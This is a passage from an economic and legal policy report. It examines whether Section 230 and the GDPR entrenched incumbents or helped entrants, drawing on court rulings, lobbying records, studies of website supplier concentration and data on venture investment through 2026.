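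In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled for AOL, holding that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so Section 230 protects a service even after someone complains. The judges reasoned that a service with millions of users could not investigate every complaint, and that if complaints made it liable, it would delete whatever anyone objected to. Inserra considers this a faithful reading of the law. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in 2020 that Congress may have meant only to stop courts from treating websites as publishers, leaving them liable for material they knew about.

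Other courts followed Zeran. In 1998 a judge protected AOL from a suit over a gossip column even though AOL had paid to distribute the column, as Milken Institute's *Tech Regulation Digest* notes. The main limit came in 2008, when an appeals court held that the housing site Roommates.com had helped create unlawful content by requiring users to state preferences about matters such as family status. Courts now ask whether the defendant runs an online service, whether the claim treats it as a publisher, and whether somebody else provided the content.

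AOL paid to win Zeran v. America Online, and every later start-up could rely on the precedent for free. By contrast, an incumbent that pays to win a regulatory approval usually keeps the benefit, as Monsanto and Mahyco did with their cotton data in India.

### What the shield saves a start-up

The main saving from Section 230 is in legal fees. A company protected by the law asks the judge to dismiss a suit at the start. Inserra, using a 2019 report by the start-up lobby group Engine, puts the cost of that request at $15,000 to $40,000, and sometimes as much as $80,000. If the case goes further, the two sides must exchange documents and question witnesses, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars even for a company that wins.

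Engine (2020), in comments to the US communications regulator, cites average funding of $78,000 for a new start-up. The table compares that sum with a better-funded company's $5 million. The $300,000 suit illustrates a case that goes beyond the first stage.

| Cost of one suit | Share of $78,000 | Share of $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000, dismissed early | 19% | 0.3% |
| $40,000, dismissed early | 51% | 0.8% |
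| $80,000, dismissed early | 103% | 1.6% |
| $300,000, goes on | 385% | 6% |

Even with Section 230's protection, a single suit could take half of an average start-up's money, and without it the suit would probably end the company. That average is misleading, though, because it comes from 2014 data on start-ups of every kind, and a site with enough users to attract lawsuits has usually raised far more. Most small sites are also never sued. If one in fifty were sued each year, the difference between a $40,000 case and a $300,000 one would average $5,200 a year per site. The protection is worth more than that to investors because a single bad case can wipe out the company, and because the protection discourages people from suing.

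Section 230 also saves platforms money on moderation. Engine reports that people posted 5,000 tweets a day in 2007, 300,000 in 2008 and 2.5 million in 2009. If a moderator needed a minute for each, Twitter would have needed about 10 moderators working eight-hour days in 2007, 625 in 2008 and over 5,000 in 2009, which no start-up growing at that speed could have hired.

But without Section 230, courts might have extended the CompuServe ruling rather than the Prodigy one, and Twitter would have had to review only the posts that drew complaints. If one tweet in 10,000 drew a complaint, Twitter would have had to review 30 a day in 2008. Supporters of Section 230 tend to argue against a duty to check every post, and the case for the law is very strong if that is the alternative. It is a good deal weaker if the alternative is a duty to answer complaints, though lawsuits over disputed complaints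 would still have been expensive.

### Looking for the entrants

The best-known comparison between countries is law professor Anupam Chander's 2014 article *How Law Made Silicon Valley*. Chander argued that American judges and legislators changed the law around 2000 to favour internet companies, much as nineteenth-century judges had favoured industry. Europe and Asia gave more weight to the risks. The European Union's 2000 directive on electronic commerce, for example, protected a host only until it knew about unlawful material, which is roughly the CompuServe rule. Chander thought stricter liability, rigid copyright and strong privacy law in Europe and Asia had held back entrepreneurs there, while American companies grew at home and then expanded abroad.

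Chander's comparison combines three kinds of law, and Section 230 is only part of one of them. The United States also had more venture capital, leading universities and a large market with one language. American companies came to dominate European markets under Europe's own rules. This fits his account if those rules mainly hurt small firms, since the American companies already had lawyers when they arrived, but it also fits the view that liability mattered little. Asia is harder for him to explain. Naver has long led Google in South Korean search. China holds platforms responsible for much of what users post, yet it produced ByteDance, whose TikTok became the strongest challenger Facebook has faced. China also blocked most American rivals, so its example shows only that strict liability does not always prevent large platforms from emerging.

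In a 2011 paper with a cleaner design, Josh Lerner, an economist at Harvard Business School, compared venture capital for cloud computing in the US and Europe before and after a US court ruling. In August 2008 an appeals court had ruled that the cable company Cablevision could record programmes for customers on its own servers without directly infringing copyright. The decision made it safer to store other people's content remotely, and European law did not change with it. Lerner estimated that the ruling had led to an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion of investment in American cloud companies over two and a half years.

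The study is about copyright, which Section 230 excludes, and cloud storage rather than social media. It supports the general point that investors respond when a court removes a legal risk, but it cannot show how much of the investment in Google or Facebook depended on Section 230. It also measures money invested rather than whether new firms took customers from established ones.

Two other figures often appear in the debate. Engine cites a 2014 survey in which 78 per cent of venture capitalists said that new liability for users' content would deter them from investing in online platforms. The survey also concerned copyright, and investors had strong reason to oppose liability. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology site Techdirt, found in 2019 that 28 per cent of social media start-ups had succeeded, compared with just under 8 per cent in digital music, where copyright law gives a weaker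 safe harbour. Music start-ups usually also have to buy licences from a few large record companies, which could easily account for the gap. Masnick published the study with NetChoice, a trade association whose members included Google and Facebook.

Section 230 covered every website in the United States at once, so there is no comparable group without it. Much of the remaining evidence comes from people and groups with a stake in the answer, including start-up lobbyists, trade associations and former employees of the platforms. Their argument about fixed costs is economically sound and the evidence doesn't contradict it, but nobody has measured how many firms the law brought into the market.

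### A subsidy, but to whom?

Critics call the immunity a subsidy to large companies. Goldman, a law professor and one of the law's best-known defenders, agrees that it is a subsidy. A newspaper can be liable for printing a reader's libellous letter, but a website that carries the same words is not, so it avoids the cost of checking them. He thinks the subsidy to large companies nevertheless "plants the seeds of their future destruction", because their next competitor receives it too.

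Each side has a point, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that, without immunity, one post in ten million would lead to a successful claim costing $50,000. Immunity then saves a forum with ten million posts a year $50,000, and a platform with 100 billion posts $500 million. The subsidy grows with scale, but both sites save half a cent per post, so the savings on claims give neither an advantage over the other. Immunity also spares sites fixed costs, such as the legal department and moderation system they would otherwise need before launch, and this saving is far larger for the forum relative to its size. Overall, the immunity helps small platforms compete with large ones, and helps platforms of every size compete with publishers.

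Newspapers were incumbents in a neighbouring market in 1996, and Section 230 favoured the newcomers over them. Perault (2021), in *Section 230 Reform*, reports that some reformers want to let news publishers bargain jointly with platforms as compensation for the unequal liability rules. Perault, who worked on public policy at Facebook before moving to Duke University, opposes the idea because it would exempt publishers from antitrust law. Newspapers get the same protection as platforms for comments on their own websites. They lost much of their advertising because online adverts were cheaper and better targeted, which had little to do with libel law.

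Zephyr Teachout, a law professor who favours stronger antitrust policy, argues more broadly in CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Section 230* (2021) that it is a mistake to discuss the law apart from antitrust and public utility policy, since Section 230 "was born along with consolidation". On this view, a safe harbour can help many sites start but may do nothing to stop one of them from winning the market and buying its rivals. That is a fair criticism of relying on Section 230 alone to keep markets open, but it doesn't show that repeal would open them.

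A dominant company can also misuse the power to remove content. The security firm Enigma accused its competitor Malwarebytes of labelling Enigma's software a threat so that customers would block it. Malwarebytes claimed protection under Section 230, but an appeals court held that the law does not cover blocking for anticompetitive reasons. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2020. Courts can therefore deal with some abuse without withdrawing protection from everyone.

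### Facebook changes its position

In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, the first major narrowing of Section 230. The law was a response to Backpage, a classified advertising site that carried many adverts for sex, including some for trafficked children. FOSTA made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. It also allowed some state prosecutions and lawsuits over sex trafficking that Section 230 might have blocked.

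The internet industry had opposed an earlier version of the bill, but its main lobby group, the Internet Association, backed it in November 2017 after senators narrowed the text. Facebook then endorsed it publicly, and was one of the first technology companies to do so, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF also notes that several dating sites closed after the law passed, and that Facebook announced its own dating service within weeks. Craigslist shut its personal adverts in March 2018, two days after the Senate vote, because it thought the risk to its other services was too great.

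Facebook's support for FOSTA looks like a case of raising rivals' costs, but several facts complicate that reading. Facebook could not have built a dating service in a few weeks, so it had probably planned one before the law passed. The incumbent in online dating was Match Group, which owned Tinder. FOSTA did not close Tinder, and Match's shares fell by about a fifth on the day Facebook announced its service. Facebook had another reason to support the bill, since it was under heavy criticism in Congress over Russian interference in the 2016 election. The industry's documented influence on the text made the law narrower for everyone, including small sites.

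The harm to small sites is better documented than Facebook's motive, although the evidence consists of individual closures. A site with a dozen employees could not judge whether a prosecutor would think it had "facilitated" prostitution, and it had little to gain from finding out. In June 2021 the Government Accountability Office reported that federal prosecutors had brought only one case under FOSTA's new criminal provision. They had relied on older laws, and had seized Backpage days before the president signed the bill. One person had sought damages under the new civil provision, and a court had dismissed the suit. The GAO also found that sites selling sex had scattered, some of them abroad, which made it harder for police to gather evidence.

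FOSTA therefore seems to have affected competition mainly through fear. Prosecutors almost never enforced it, and a large company's lawyers could advise that prosecution was unlikely, but a small site that closed out of fear still lost its business. A count of fines or cases would not include such closures.

In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, went further and told a House committee that large platforms should have immunity only if they could show that they had adequate systems for finding and removing unlawful content. Perault notes that Facebook already had most of the procedures such a rule would require. EFF thought Facebook had "the most to gain from decimating the law".

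Such a condition would also have made it harder for start-ups to get lawsuits dismissed early, which they rely on. A judge would have needed evidence to decide whether a site's systems were adequate, and the site would have had to pay to produce it. Zuckerberg did suggest that the standard could be proportionate to a platform's size, which a company trying only to crush small rivals would have had no reason to offer. But a start-up would still have had to prove that it met its lighter standard.

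Facebook grew under unconditional immunity. By 2021 it employed more than 50,000 people and could afford conditions that would have ruined it in 2004. Its change of position resembles Monsanto's defence of insecticide rules in 1995. Congress did not adopt conditional immunity, so the proposal is evidence only of a motive to entrench.

### Rules for large platforms only

One way to reduce the burden on small sites is to withdraw or limit the immunity only for large ones. Senator Josh Hawley proposed this in 2019. His bill would have covered companies with more than 30 million monthly users in the United States, more than 300 million worldwide, or more than $500 million in yearly revenue. To keep the immunity, they would have had to persuade a federal agency that they moderated without political bias.

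In the *Antitrust Chronicle* issue, Goldman and Jess Miers argue that size-based distinctions are not good policy for Section 230. One difficulty is how to measure size. Perault gives rough staff numbers for early 2021: 135,000 at Google, 4,500 at Twitter and 700 at Reddit. Reddit had more than 50 million daily users, so a threshold based on users would have grouped it with the largest platforms, while one based on staff would have exempted it. Reddit also depended on volunteer moderators, so it might have been unable to follow a rule designed around Facebook's paid staff.

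Backpage was a small company too, so any threshold high enough to exempt start-ups might have exempted it. Recent laws on frontier AI contain similar thresholds. The neutrality requirement in Hawley's bill was another flaw. As EFF argues of such rules in general, nobody knows whether a filter that removes political spam is neutral, and only rich companies can afford to litigate the question.

### Repeal bills and a costlier shield in 2026

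Members of both parties now want to end the law. Many Democrats think platforms remove too little harmful material, while many Republicans think they remove too much conservative speech. Legislators introduced at least 18 bills to change Section 230 in 2020 alone. In December 2025, the Republican Lindsey Graham, the Democrat Dick Durbin and eight other senators introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate, which would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill's enactment. According to *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), from Durbin's office, the bill is meant to let people harmed online take companies to court.

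The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on Section 230 on 18 March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court*, 2026). A week later, after juries in New Mexico and California had found social media companies liable for harm, Durbin again called for repeal (MLex, *US Sen. Durbin calls to end Section 230*, 2026). The bill has not come to a vote and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, when Durbin retires.

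The STOP CSAM Act, a narrower bill with better prospects, would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated it. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reports that the Act is part of an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill. Mullin (2026), who works for EFF, wrote on 4 December in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote* that Congress was likely to vote the following week. Mullin objects that the measure threatens encrypted messaging and that attaching it to a defence bill leaves little time for debate.

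After full repeal, platforms would still defeat many claims under the First Amendment, but more slowly and at greater expense. The law would therefore not simply return to where it stood in 1995. A two-year countdown would also force Congress to write any replacement while the leading platforms are far richer than AOL was, though they would face a much more attentive public than online services did in 1996.

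The courts have meanwhile reduced Section 230's value to platforms without any new statute. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, refused to hear an early appeal from Meta, Facebook's parent company, in a group of suits over social media addiction. The court held that Section 230 offers a defence to liability but not immunity from a lawsuit, as Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* summarised it. A company that fails to get a suit dismissed under Section 230 must therefore usually wait until the case ends to appeal that decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, counted 2,400 suits that could now proceed, while Masnick put the number at more than 3,000.

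Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech to Fight*, worries most about services without Meta's money. Masnick, in an article on the Techdirt page *section 230* (maintained by Masnick and Beadon), agrees that early dismissal was the main point of the law. He cites Kosseff, who thinks the judges misread the legislative history. In 1996 negotiators from both houses added the words "No cause of action may be brought", which Kosseff reads as a sign that they meant to prevent lawsuits, not merely defeat them. The ruling is less drastic than its critics suggest, since trial judges can still dismiss a case at the start. It matters when a judge wrongly refuses to, because it makes the $300,000 outcome in the earlier table, which a small company cannot survive, more likely.

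Some judges still apply the older reading of Section 230, under which it protects platforms' recommendations. In the Ninth Circuit's *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), decided on 3 November, a trafficking victim argued that Instagram's recommendations had connected traffickers with vulnerable users. The court held that Section 230 barred that claim, although it revived part of the rest of the case. The ruling does not bind later courts, but it shows how little FOSTA has helped its intended beneficiaries, trafficking victims, to sue in a court whose decisions cover most of the large platforms. An appeals court in Philadelphia took a different view in 2024, treating TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech.

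### Text that no user wrote

Section 230 protects a company from liability for information provided by somebody else. When a chatbot writes a false accusation, it is hard to identify anyone else who provided it. Cox, the law's co-author, told the libertarian magazine Reason that companies have no immunity for content they helped create. AI companies might reply that a model only rearranges what other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* counters with law professor Eugene Volokh's argument that people also assemble libels from words they have encountered before, and the law still holds them responsible.

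No court has settled whether Section 230 covers generative AI, but companies seem unsure of the defence. Fortune (2025) reported that the chatbot company Character.AI had not invoked Section 230 in a lawsuit over harm to a user. Hawley's 2023 bill to explicitly exclude generative AI from the law did not pass. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) finds that courts have become more reluctant to apply the protection early in AI cases.

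In the first rulings, the Section 230 defence depended on who had written the content. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes two decisions from March 2026 about Facebook advertisements. In Bouck, the judge denied Meta the defence because its AI tools had allegedly contributed to the wording. In Suddeth, the judge accepted the defence because the plaintiffs complained about how Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements written by others. The Bouck plaintiffs still lost in June, on the ground that federal securities law preempted their claims.

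If courts settle on this line, the effect on competition will be mixed. Meta and Google would keep their protection for the posts and links that make up most of their business, and lose it only where their own models write the text. A start-up that sells only a chatbot would have no protected business. Yet chatbot companies have raised money and entered the market in large numbers since 2022 without assured immunity. Their investors may have expected a safe harbour later, or may have thought the market large enough to pay for the lawsuits. Their entry counts against the stronger claim that online start-ups cannot get started without a safe harbour, though many of these firms had raised sums that the average founder with $78,000 could not.

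## GDPR and concentration among web technology suppliers, 2012 to 2019

The GDPR added a legal risk for websites that pass on their visitors' data, as most do, whereas Section 230 had removed one for websites that carry other people's words. A typical news site uses outside companies to sell its advertising, count its readers, play its videos and provide share buttons. When a page loads, the reader's browser contacts each of these suppliers. Many of them store a cookie, a small identifying file that lets them recognise the same browser on other sites. By 2018 Google and Facebook together collected more than half of the world's spending on digital advertising.

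People who favour early rules fear that incumbents capture late ones, and the GDPR is a good case for testing this.

### Four years of lobbying

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the GDPR in January 2012. It would replace a 1995 directive that each country enforced in its own way, with maximum fines ranging from €12,000 to €600,000. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national ministers. In March 2013 the Parliament's civil liberties committee faced 3,133 amendments and postponed its vote, according to Agence Europe's *Vote postponed after 3133 personal data amendments introduced* (2013). By October the campaign group EDRi had counted more than 4,000 amendments across the Parliament, according to its *Data protection series* (2013).

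The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom obtained the letters that lobbyists had sent to the Dutch government. Its report *The lobby-tomy 3* (2016) lists dentists, toy makers, Jewish genealogical societies and the mayor of Amsterdam among the senders. The Dutch employers' federation sent almost a tenth of the letters. Google, Microsoft and Facebook are not on the list, but Microsoft belonged to nine of the associations in the Industry Coalition for Data Protection, which did not want more data protection despite its name. The three companies also funded the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank that appears in La Quadrature du Net's collection of lobby papers, *Lobbies on dataprotection*.

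*Choosing lobbying sides* (Atikcan and Chalmers, 2018) found that businesses were split over the GDPR. Finance and retail firms, which faced unusual costs, lobbied against it, while a larger, more varied group of firms with more lobbying power supported it. But a firm can support a law and still want it to be mild. *Shifting battlegrounds* (2026), which used machine learning to sort the lobby documents from two consultations, finds that firms first tried to influence what the law would cover and only later took up the interests of other groups.

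The institutions were far apart on the size of fines. The Commission proposed a ceiling of €1 million or 2 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, while the Parliament's committee wanted €100 million or 5 per cent, as the legal news site JD Supra reported. The final ceiling is €20 million or 4 per cent, whichever is higher.

*The Politics of Datafication*, a doctoral thesis (Hildén, 2019), compares each institution's version of the GDPR with what lobbyists had requested. Business groups dominated the Commission's early consultations, yet its draft was closer to what civil society groups wanted. Members of the Parliament took up many business proposals until June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Public concern about privacy rose suddenly, and supporters of strict rules gained the advantage. In October the Parliament's civil liberties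 committee adopted its position by 51 votes to 1 (European Parliament, 2013). The Council, which was much less open about its work, mostly sided with business, and the final law resembled its version more than the Parliament's.

This sequence fits Bernstein's view that an industry has least influence just after a public outcry, although the outcry here was about government spying. It also suggests that business weakened the law. Hildén does not attribute this to lobbying alone, because most of the people involved already assumed that collecting and exchanging data brought progress and security. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this may be weak capture by business in general. It is not evidence that Google or Facebook wrote the law, and none of these accounts links their lobbying to the provisions that later helped them.

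The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and gave companies until 25 May 2018 to comply.

### What the law changed for a website

The GDPR counts online identifiers, such as an IP address or the number in a cookie, as personal data. Anyone who uses such data needs one of six legal grounds. Regulators have maintained that websites and their suppliers should rely on consent, which visitors must actively give after learning what the data is for and which companies will receive it. EU rules had required consent for cookies since 2009, but the penalties for ignoring them were small.

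A website also remains responsible for its visitors' data when it hires someone else to handle it. It has to make sure its suppliers obey the law, and visitors may be able to sue it for harm a supplier caused. In July 2019 the European Court of Justice applied this principle to Fashion ID, an online clothes shop that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its pages, holding it jointly responsible with Facebook for the steps in handling the data that the two had determined together.

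The maximum GDPR fine for a company with less than €500 million in annual revenue is €20 million, so a site that takes in €2 million a year could in theory owe ten times its revenue. Regulators have to keep fines proportionate, but Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) point out in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* that in 2018 nobody could yet see a pattern in how regulators would calculate them.

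A website owner could lower all these risks by using fewer suppliers. The effect on competition depended on which suppliers owners dropped.

### How a leader can shrink and still gain

Suppose 1,000 websites each get visitor statistics from one of six suppliers. When a privacy law takes effect, 250 of the websites stop collecting statistics. The largest supplier loses 10% of its customers, and each of the other five loses 40%.

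| | Websites before | Share before | Websites after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 500 | 50% | 450 | 60% |
| Each of five rivals | 100 | 10% | 60 | 8% |
| All six | 1,000 | 100% | 750 | 100% |
| Sum of squared shares | | 3,000 | | 3,920 |

Every company is worse off, including the leader, which has 50 fewer customers. But the leader now serves six of every ten remaining customers instead of five. If all six companies had lost a quarter of their customers, the shares and the score of 3,000 would have stayed the same. Concentration measures reflect only relative losses, so the score can rise even if the leader would have preferred no law.

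### The week of the deadline

For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg started from the 2,000 most visited sites in each of the 28 EU countries, in the United States, in Canada and worldwide. After they removed duplicates and sites that their software could not load, more than 27,000 remained. The software opened each home page as if from France and recorded every outside company that the browser contacted. It scanned the sites just before the GDPR deadline and then 13 more times, up to December 2018. *Management Science* published the final version of the paper in 2023.

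The average site used 14.5 suppliers before the deadline and 12.4 one week after it, a fall of 15 per cent. About three quarters of the fall came within days of 25 May. Concentration, measured as the sum of squared market shares, rose by 17 per cent, from 146 to 171. These scores are low because they treat all web technology as one market and count each Google product as a separate supplier. The four largest categories, which cover 94 per cent of the links the researchers could classify, give a better picture.

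| Category | Change in suppliers per site | Concentration before | Concentration after | Leading product | How often sites kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | −24.1% | 348 | 436 | Google's ad platform | 98.9% |
| Hosting | −9.7% | 1,892 | 1,936 | Google APIs | 74.3% |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | 4,116 | 4,355 | Google Analytics | 93.5% |
| Social media | −11.5% | 4,251 | 4,412 | Facebook | 87.2% |

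The last column counts only sites that had used both the leading product and a competitor and then dropped one. In advertising, these sites dropped Google about 1 time in 90. American regulators at the time looked closely at mergers that would add 100 points to the concentration score of a concentrated market. In a single week, the score rose by 239 points in audience measurement and 161 in social media. Mergers are permanent, however, and it was not yet clear whether these increases would last.

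The combined share of Google's products in all links between sites and suppliers rose from 28.8 to 31.9 per cent, and Facebook's share rose from 3.4 to 3.6 per cent. Among the remaining suppliers, concentration fell by 6 per cent. But both companies also lost customers. The share of sites using Google Analytics fell from 78.3 to 72.0 per cent, Google's ad platform from 62.8 to 57.2 per cent, and Facebook from 49.8 to 45.0 per cent.

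Concentration rose in the large categories but fell slightly in two small ones, customer service chat and "native" advertising, which imitates the articles around it. Taboola, the leader in native advertising, lost most of its contests with competitors, although there were only 23 such contests. Having fewer suppliers does not automatically raise concentration, so the increases in the large categories reflect choices that websites made.

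### What faded and what stayed

By December 2018 the average site again used about as many suppliers as before the deadline, and overall concentration was within 1 per cent of its starting point. Advertising was the exception among the large categories, with sites still using 6.3 per cent fewer advertising suppliers and that market still 6.3 per cent more concentrated.

Websites restored only about a third of the links they had cut in the first week after the May deadline. Most of the later growth came from sites connecting to suppliers they had not used before. A supplier that lost a customer at the deadline usually had not won it back by the end of the year, even though the market as a whole had recovered.

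It is also hard to know what would have happened without the law. Websites had been adding suppliers for two decades, by 6 per cent in the year before the deadline, so a return to the old level still left them slightly below the old trend. Researchers cannot check this against websites unaffected by the GDPR, because many sites outside Europe changed their practices too. Johnson (2023), in the review *Economic research on privacy regulation*, lists the lack of a suitable control group among the field's main difficulties. The fall in the first week is by far the strongest evidence, because it came suddenly, at the deadline, and in every category except privacy compliance tools, which sites needed more of.

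Johnson and colleagues suspect that websites relaxed their compliance when no fines arrived. Regulators criticised the industry's handling of consent several times but fined no company in the industry until the end of 2020. In a later survey, 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technical means to do their job. Two events support this explanation. In autumn 2020 the advertising industry introduced a stricter version of its system for recording consent, and in spring 2021 the French regulator set a deadline for websites to comply. Around each date, sites again cut suppliers and concentration rose. If the explanation is right, the fading of both effects by the end of 2018 reflects a law that nobody was enforcing, not the long-run effect of the GDPR.

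### A wider sample and a smaller effect

Peukert and colleagues followed more websites for longer: 110,706 sites over 18 months, from May 2017 to November 2018. They used a public archive that regularly records which outside companies a site contacts. Because twelve of those months came before the deadline, they could estimate how fast the use of suppliers was already growing and look for a break in the trend.

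Under GDPR, European sites with European audiences cut the number of outside domains they contacted by 7.6 per cent, and the number that set cookies by 10.4 per cent. Sites outside the EU with audiences outside the EU, to which the law did not apply, still cut their contacts by 2.2 per cent. Some companies probably found it cheaper to run one version of their site than two.

Google's products lost between 2 and 3 per cent of their connections to websites, but its market share rose by about 0.3 percentage points from 29.7 per cent. Market concentration rose by 1.7 per cent, but did not measurably change when Google was excluded. Google gained share in categories where suppliers depend on personal data, by 1.4 points in visitor analytics and 0.4 in advertising. It lost 1.1 points in video players and 0.4 in code and content delivery. Several of its advertising competitors, including AppNexus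 and LiveRamp, were among the biggest losers. Three of the five biggest winners sold security or consent tools, so the GDPR also created business for some smaller firms.

Both studies found a sudden cut in suppliers and a relative gain for Google, but Johnson and colleagues found concentration rising by 17 per cent and the other study found a rise of less than 2. Part of the difference comes from the choice of websites. Johnson and colleagues looked at the most popular sites in each country, most of them with largely European audiences, while over 60 per cent of the sites in the other study were outside the law's reach. The archive used in that study also visits sites from California, so it may have missed changes that only Europeans saw. This may not matter much, because *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the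 study, checked 775 sites and found the same fall of about 17 per cent for visitors in the EU and in the United States. But that check had only one month of data from before the deadline.

Both studies found that websites cut their suppliers sharply overall and then went back to adding them. The 2020 version projected that sites with European audiences would need 22 months to return to their old level, compared with four months for others, so the recovery that Johnson and colleagues saw by December looks fast. Both studies also found that the change lasted longest where sites shared the most personal data. Johnson and colleagues saw this in advertising, while Peukert and colleagues saw it in cookies from outside companies, whose use stayed down until the end of their data. Some of the later fall in cookies may have happened because Apple's and Mozilla's browsers began to block more of them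 in autumn 2018.

The two studies differ on concentration. In the first, the overall increase had vanished by December. In the second, Google's share in mid-November was still above its level before the deadline, and Google remained the biggest winner. The second result is less likely to reflect ordinary market growth, because the researchers could allow for earlier trends, but the gain was very small. Neither study looked at app makers, investment in start-ups or firms' own compliance costs, where the law's effects may have been larger.

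### Why websites kept the largest suppliers

The simplest explanation for the concentration is that the leading products were better. Suppose the law adds €300 a year in expected legal costs for each supplier that a site uses. Google's ad service earns the site €5,000 a year, and a small advertising exchange earns it €200. The owner keeps Google and drops the exchange, even if the two are equally careful with data. The €300 works like a fixed compliance cost paid by the supplier's customer. It does the most harm to suppliers that are worth little to each customer, as most entrants are.

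The second possible explanation is that websites chose suppliers they trusted to comply with the law. A website that shares responsibility for its suppliers' mistakes has reason to prefer one with a large legal department, and may also hope that regulators will pursue the supplier first. Johnson and Shriver, in *Data minimization & concentration*, illustrate this with the saying "Nobody gets fired for choosing IBM". Legal risk clearly influenced websites. Those with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many suppliers as those with mostly European visitors, probably because they risked a fine on their worldwide revenue to serve few Europeans.

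Google and Facebook did not make compliance especially easy. In 2018 neither had joined the industry's common system for passing on visitors' consent choices, so a website had to send each of them a separate signal. Websites kept using their products anyway, which suggests that the products' value mattered more than convenience.

Economists had expected consent itself to favour large firms, since people are more willing to consent to a company they know, and a company with many services can ask once for all of them. Johnson and colleagues tested this by comparing sites that used a consent or cookie-notice tool with sites that did not. Concentration rose by 19.8 per cent among sites with a tool and 16.5 per cent among those without, a small difference. Consent could hardly have had much effect in 2018, because most notices hid the list of suppliers or left it out, and many sites contacted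 suppliers before the visitor had clicked anything. It might matter more under strict enforcement.

Peukert and colleagues add another explanation, that the GDPR makes it riskier to send data to another company than to use it within one. Google sells advertising, analytics and hosting, and can move data between these services under its own compliance system, while three separate suppliers would have to send it to one another. A privacy law that discourages companies from sharing data therefore favors those large enough to keep it in-house.

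### A gain that the leaders had not sought

In 2012 the Commission promoted its proposal partly by saying it would help competition. Google and Facebook appear to have lobbied through associations and think tanks, and the associations whose position is clearest were trying to limit the law. Yet in the first months after the law took effect, the market shrank and both companies' shares of it grew. The GDPR is thus a real counterpart to the invented control room rule for drone makers, and it counts against Stigler's view that a law's intentions can be inferred from its effects.

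It is less certain whether the law also entrenched Google. Concentration rose by 19 per cent among suppliers that probably handled personal data and by less than 6 per cent among the rest. Data helps a company target its advertising, so rivals that lost access to it may have found it harder to catch up. But neither study measured prices or profits, and Google lost customers too. The case for entrenchment is reasonable in advertising but weak elsewhere.

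The French regulator eventually fined the market leaders. In December 2020 it fined Google €100 million over its use of cookies, far below the 4 per cent ceiling, and in January 2022 it fined Google another €150 million and Facebook €60 million. It also fined the newspaper Le Figaro €50,000 for breaking the cookie rules.

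## GDPR's effects on new firms, investment and costs, 2018 to 2026

If the GDPR protected incumbents by keeping new firms out, much of the damage would be start-ups that never raised money and apps that developers decided not to launch. Website scans can count the suppliers that sites have dropped but not these losses, so economists have looked for evidence of them in records of venture deals, app stores and cloud computing.

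### Money for start-ups

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared the monthly number of venture capital deals, in which funds buy shares in young technology companies, in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. The EU's number fell by 26.1 per cent relative to the American one after GDPR took effect, according to INFORMS (2021), which published the study. The fall was 30.3 per cent among ventures up to three years old, and about 31 per cent among those that depended more on data. Businesses selling to consumers lost more deals than those selling to other firms, and began losing them soon after the EU adopted the law in 2016. GDPR probably caused at least part of the fall, since the fall was largest where the law applied most directly.

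The 26 per cent may still overstate what Europe lost. Suppose Europe and America each have 100 deals a month and the law leads investors to move ten from Europe to America. Europe then has 90 deals and America 110, so Europe has lost 10 per cent of its deals but has fallen 18 per cent relative to America. A comparison with ventures in the rest of the world gave a similar result, which makes an overstatement less likely, although investors could have moved money there too.

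Some of the missing deals may only have been delayed. The fall was largest in the first six months, when investors had most reason to wait to see what the law meant. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, followed deals to the end of 2019 and found that part of the effect lasted. First funding rounds fell by 17.8 per cent. The pandemic began early in 2020, and nobody has a clean estimate of the law's effect since then.

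Deals also fell more when investors were farther away. They fell by 22.2 per cent for investors from outside the EU, 15.8 per cent for those from another EU country, and 12.1 per cent for those from the venture's own country. Local investors may have known better how strictly their regulator would apply the law. Jia and colleagues conclude that each country may do best by keeping its own rules lax to attract investors, even if all countries would be better off with strict ones.

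Later versions of this work are more cautious. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6 per cent. Deals led by EU investors fell by 13 per cent, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The probability of a deal with both EU and American investors rose by about 37 per cent, mainly because Americans put money into deals that Europeans led.

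The current version of the paper, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), also compares industries that rely heavily on data with those that do not. This controls for anything that affected all European start-ups alike, such as a general shortage of funds. If, for example, data-heavy European industries lost 30 per cent of their deals relative to America while other industries lost 10 per cent, the law would explain roughly the 20-point difference. On this test, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 per cent in the data-heavy industries.

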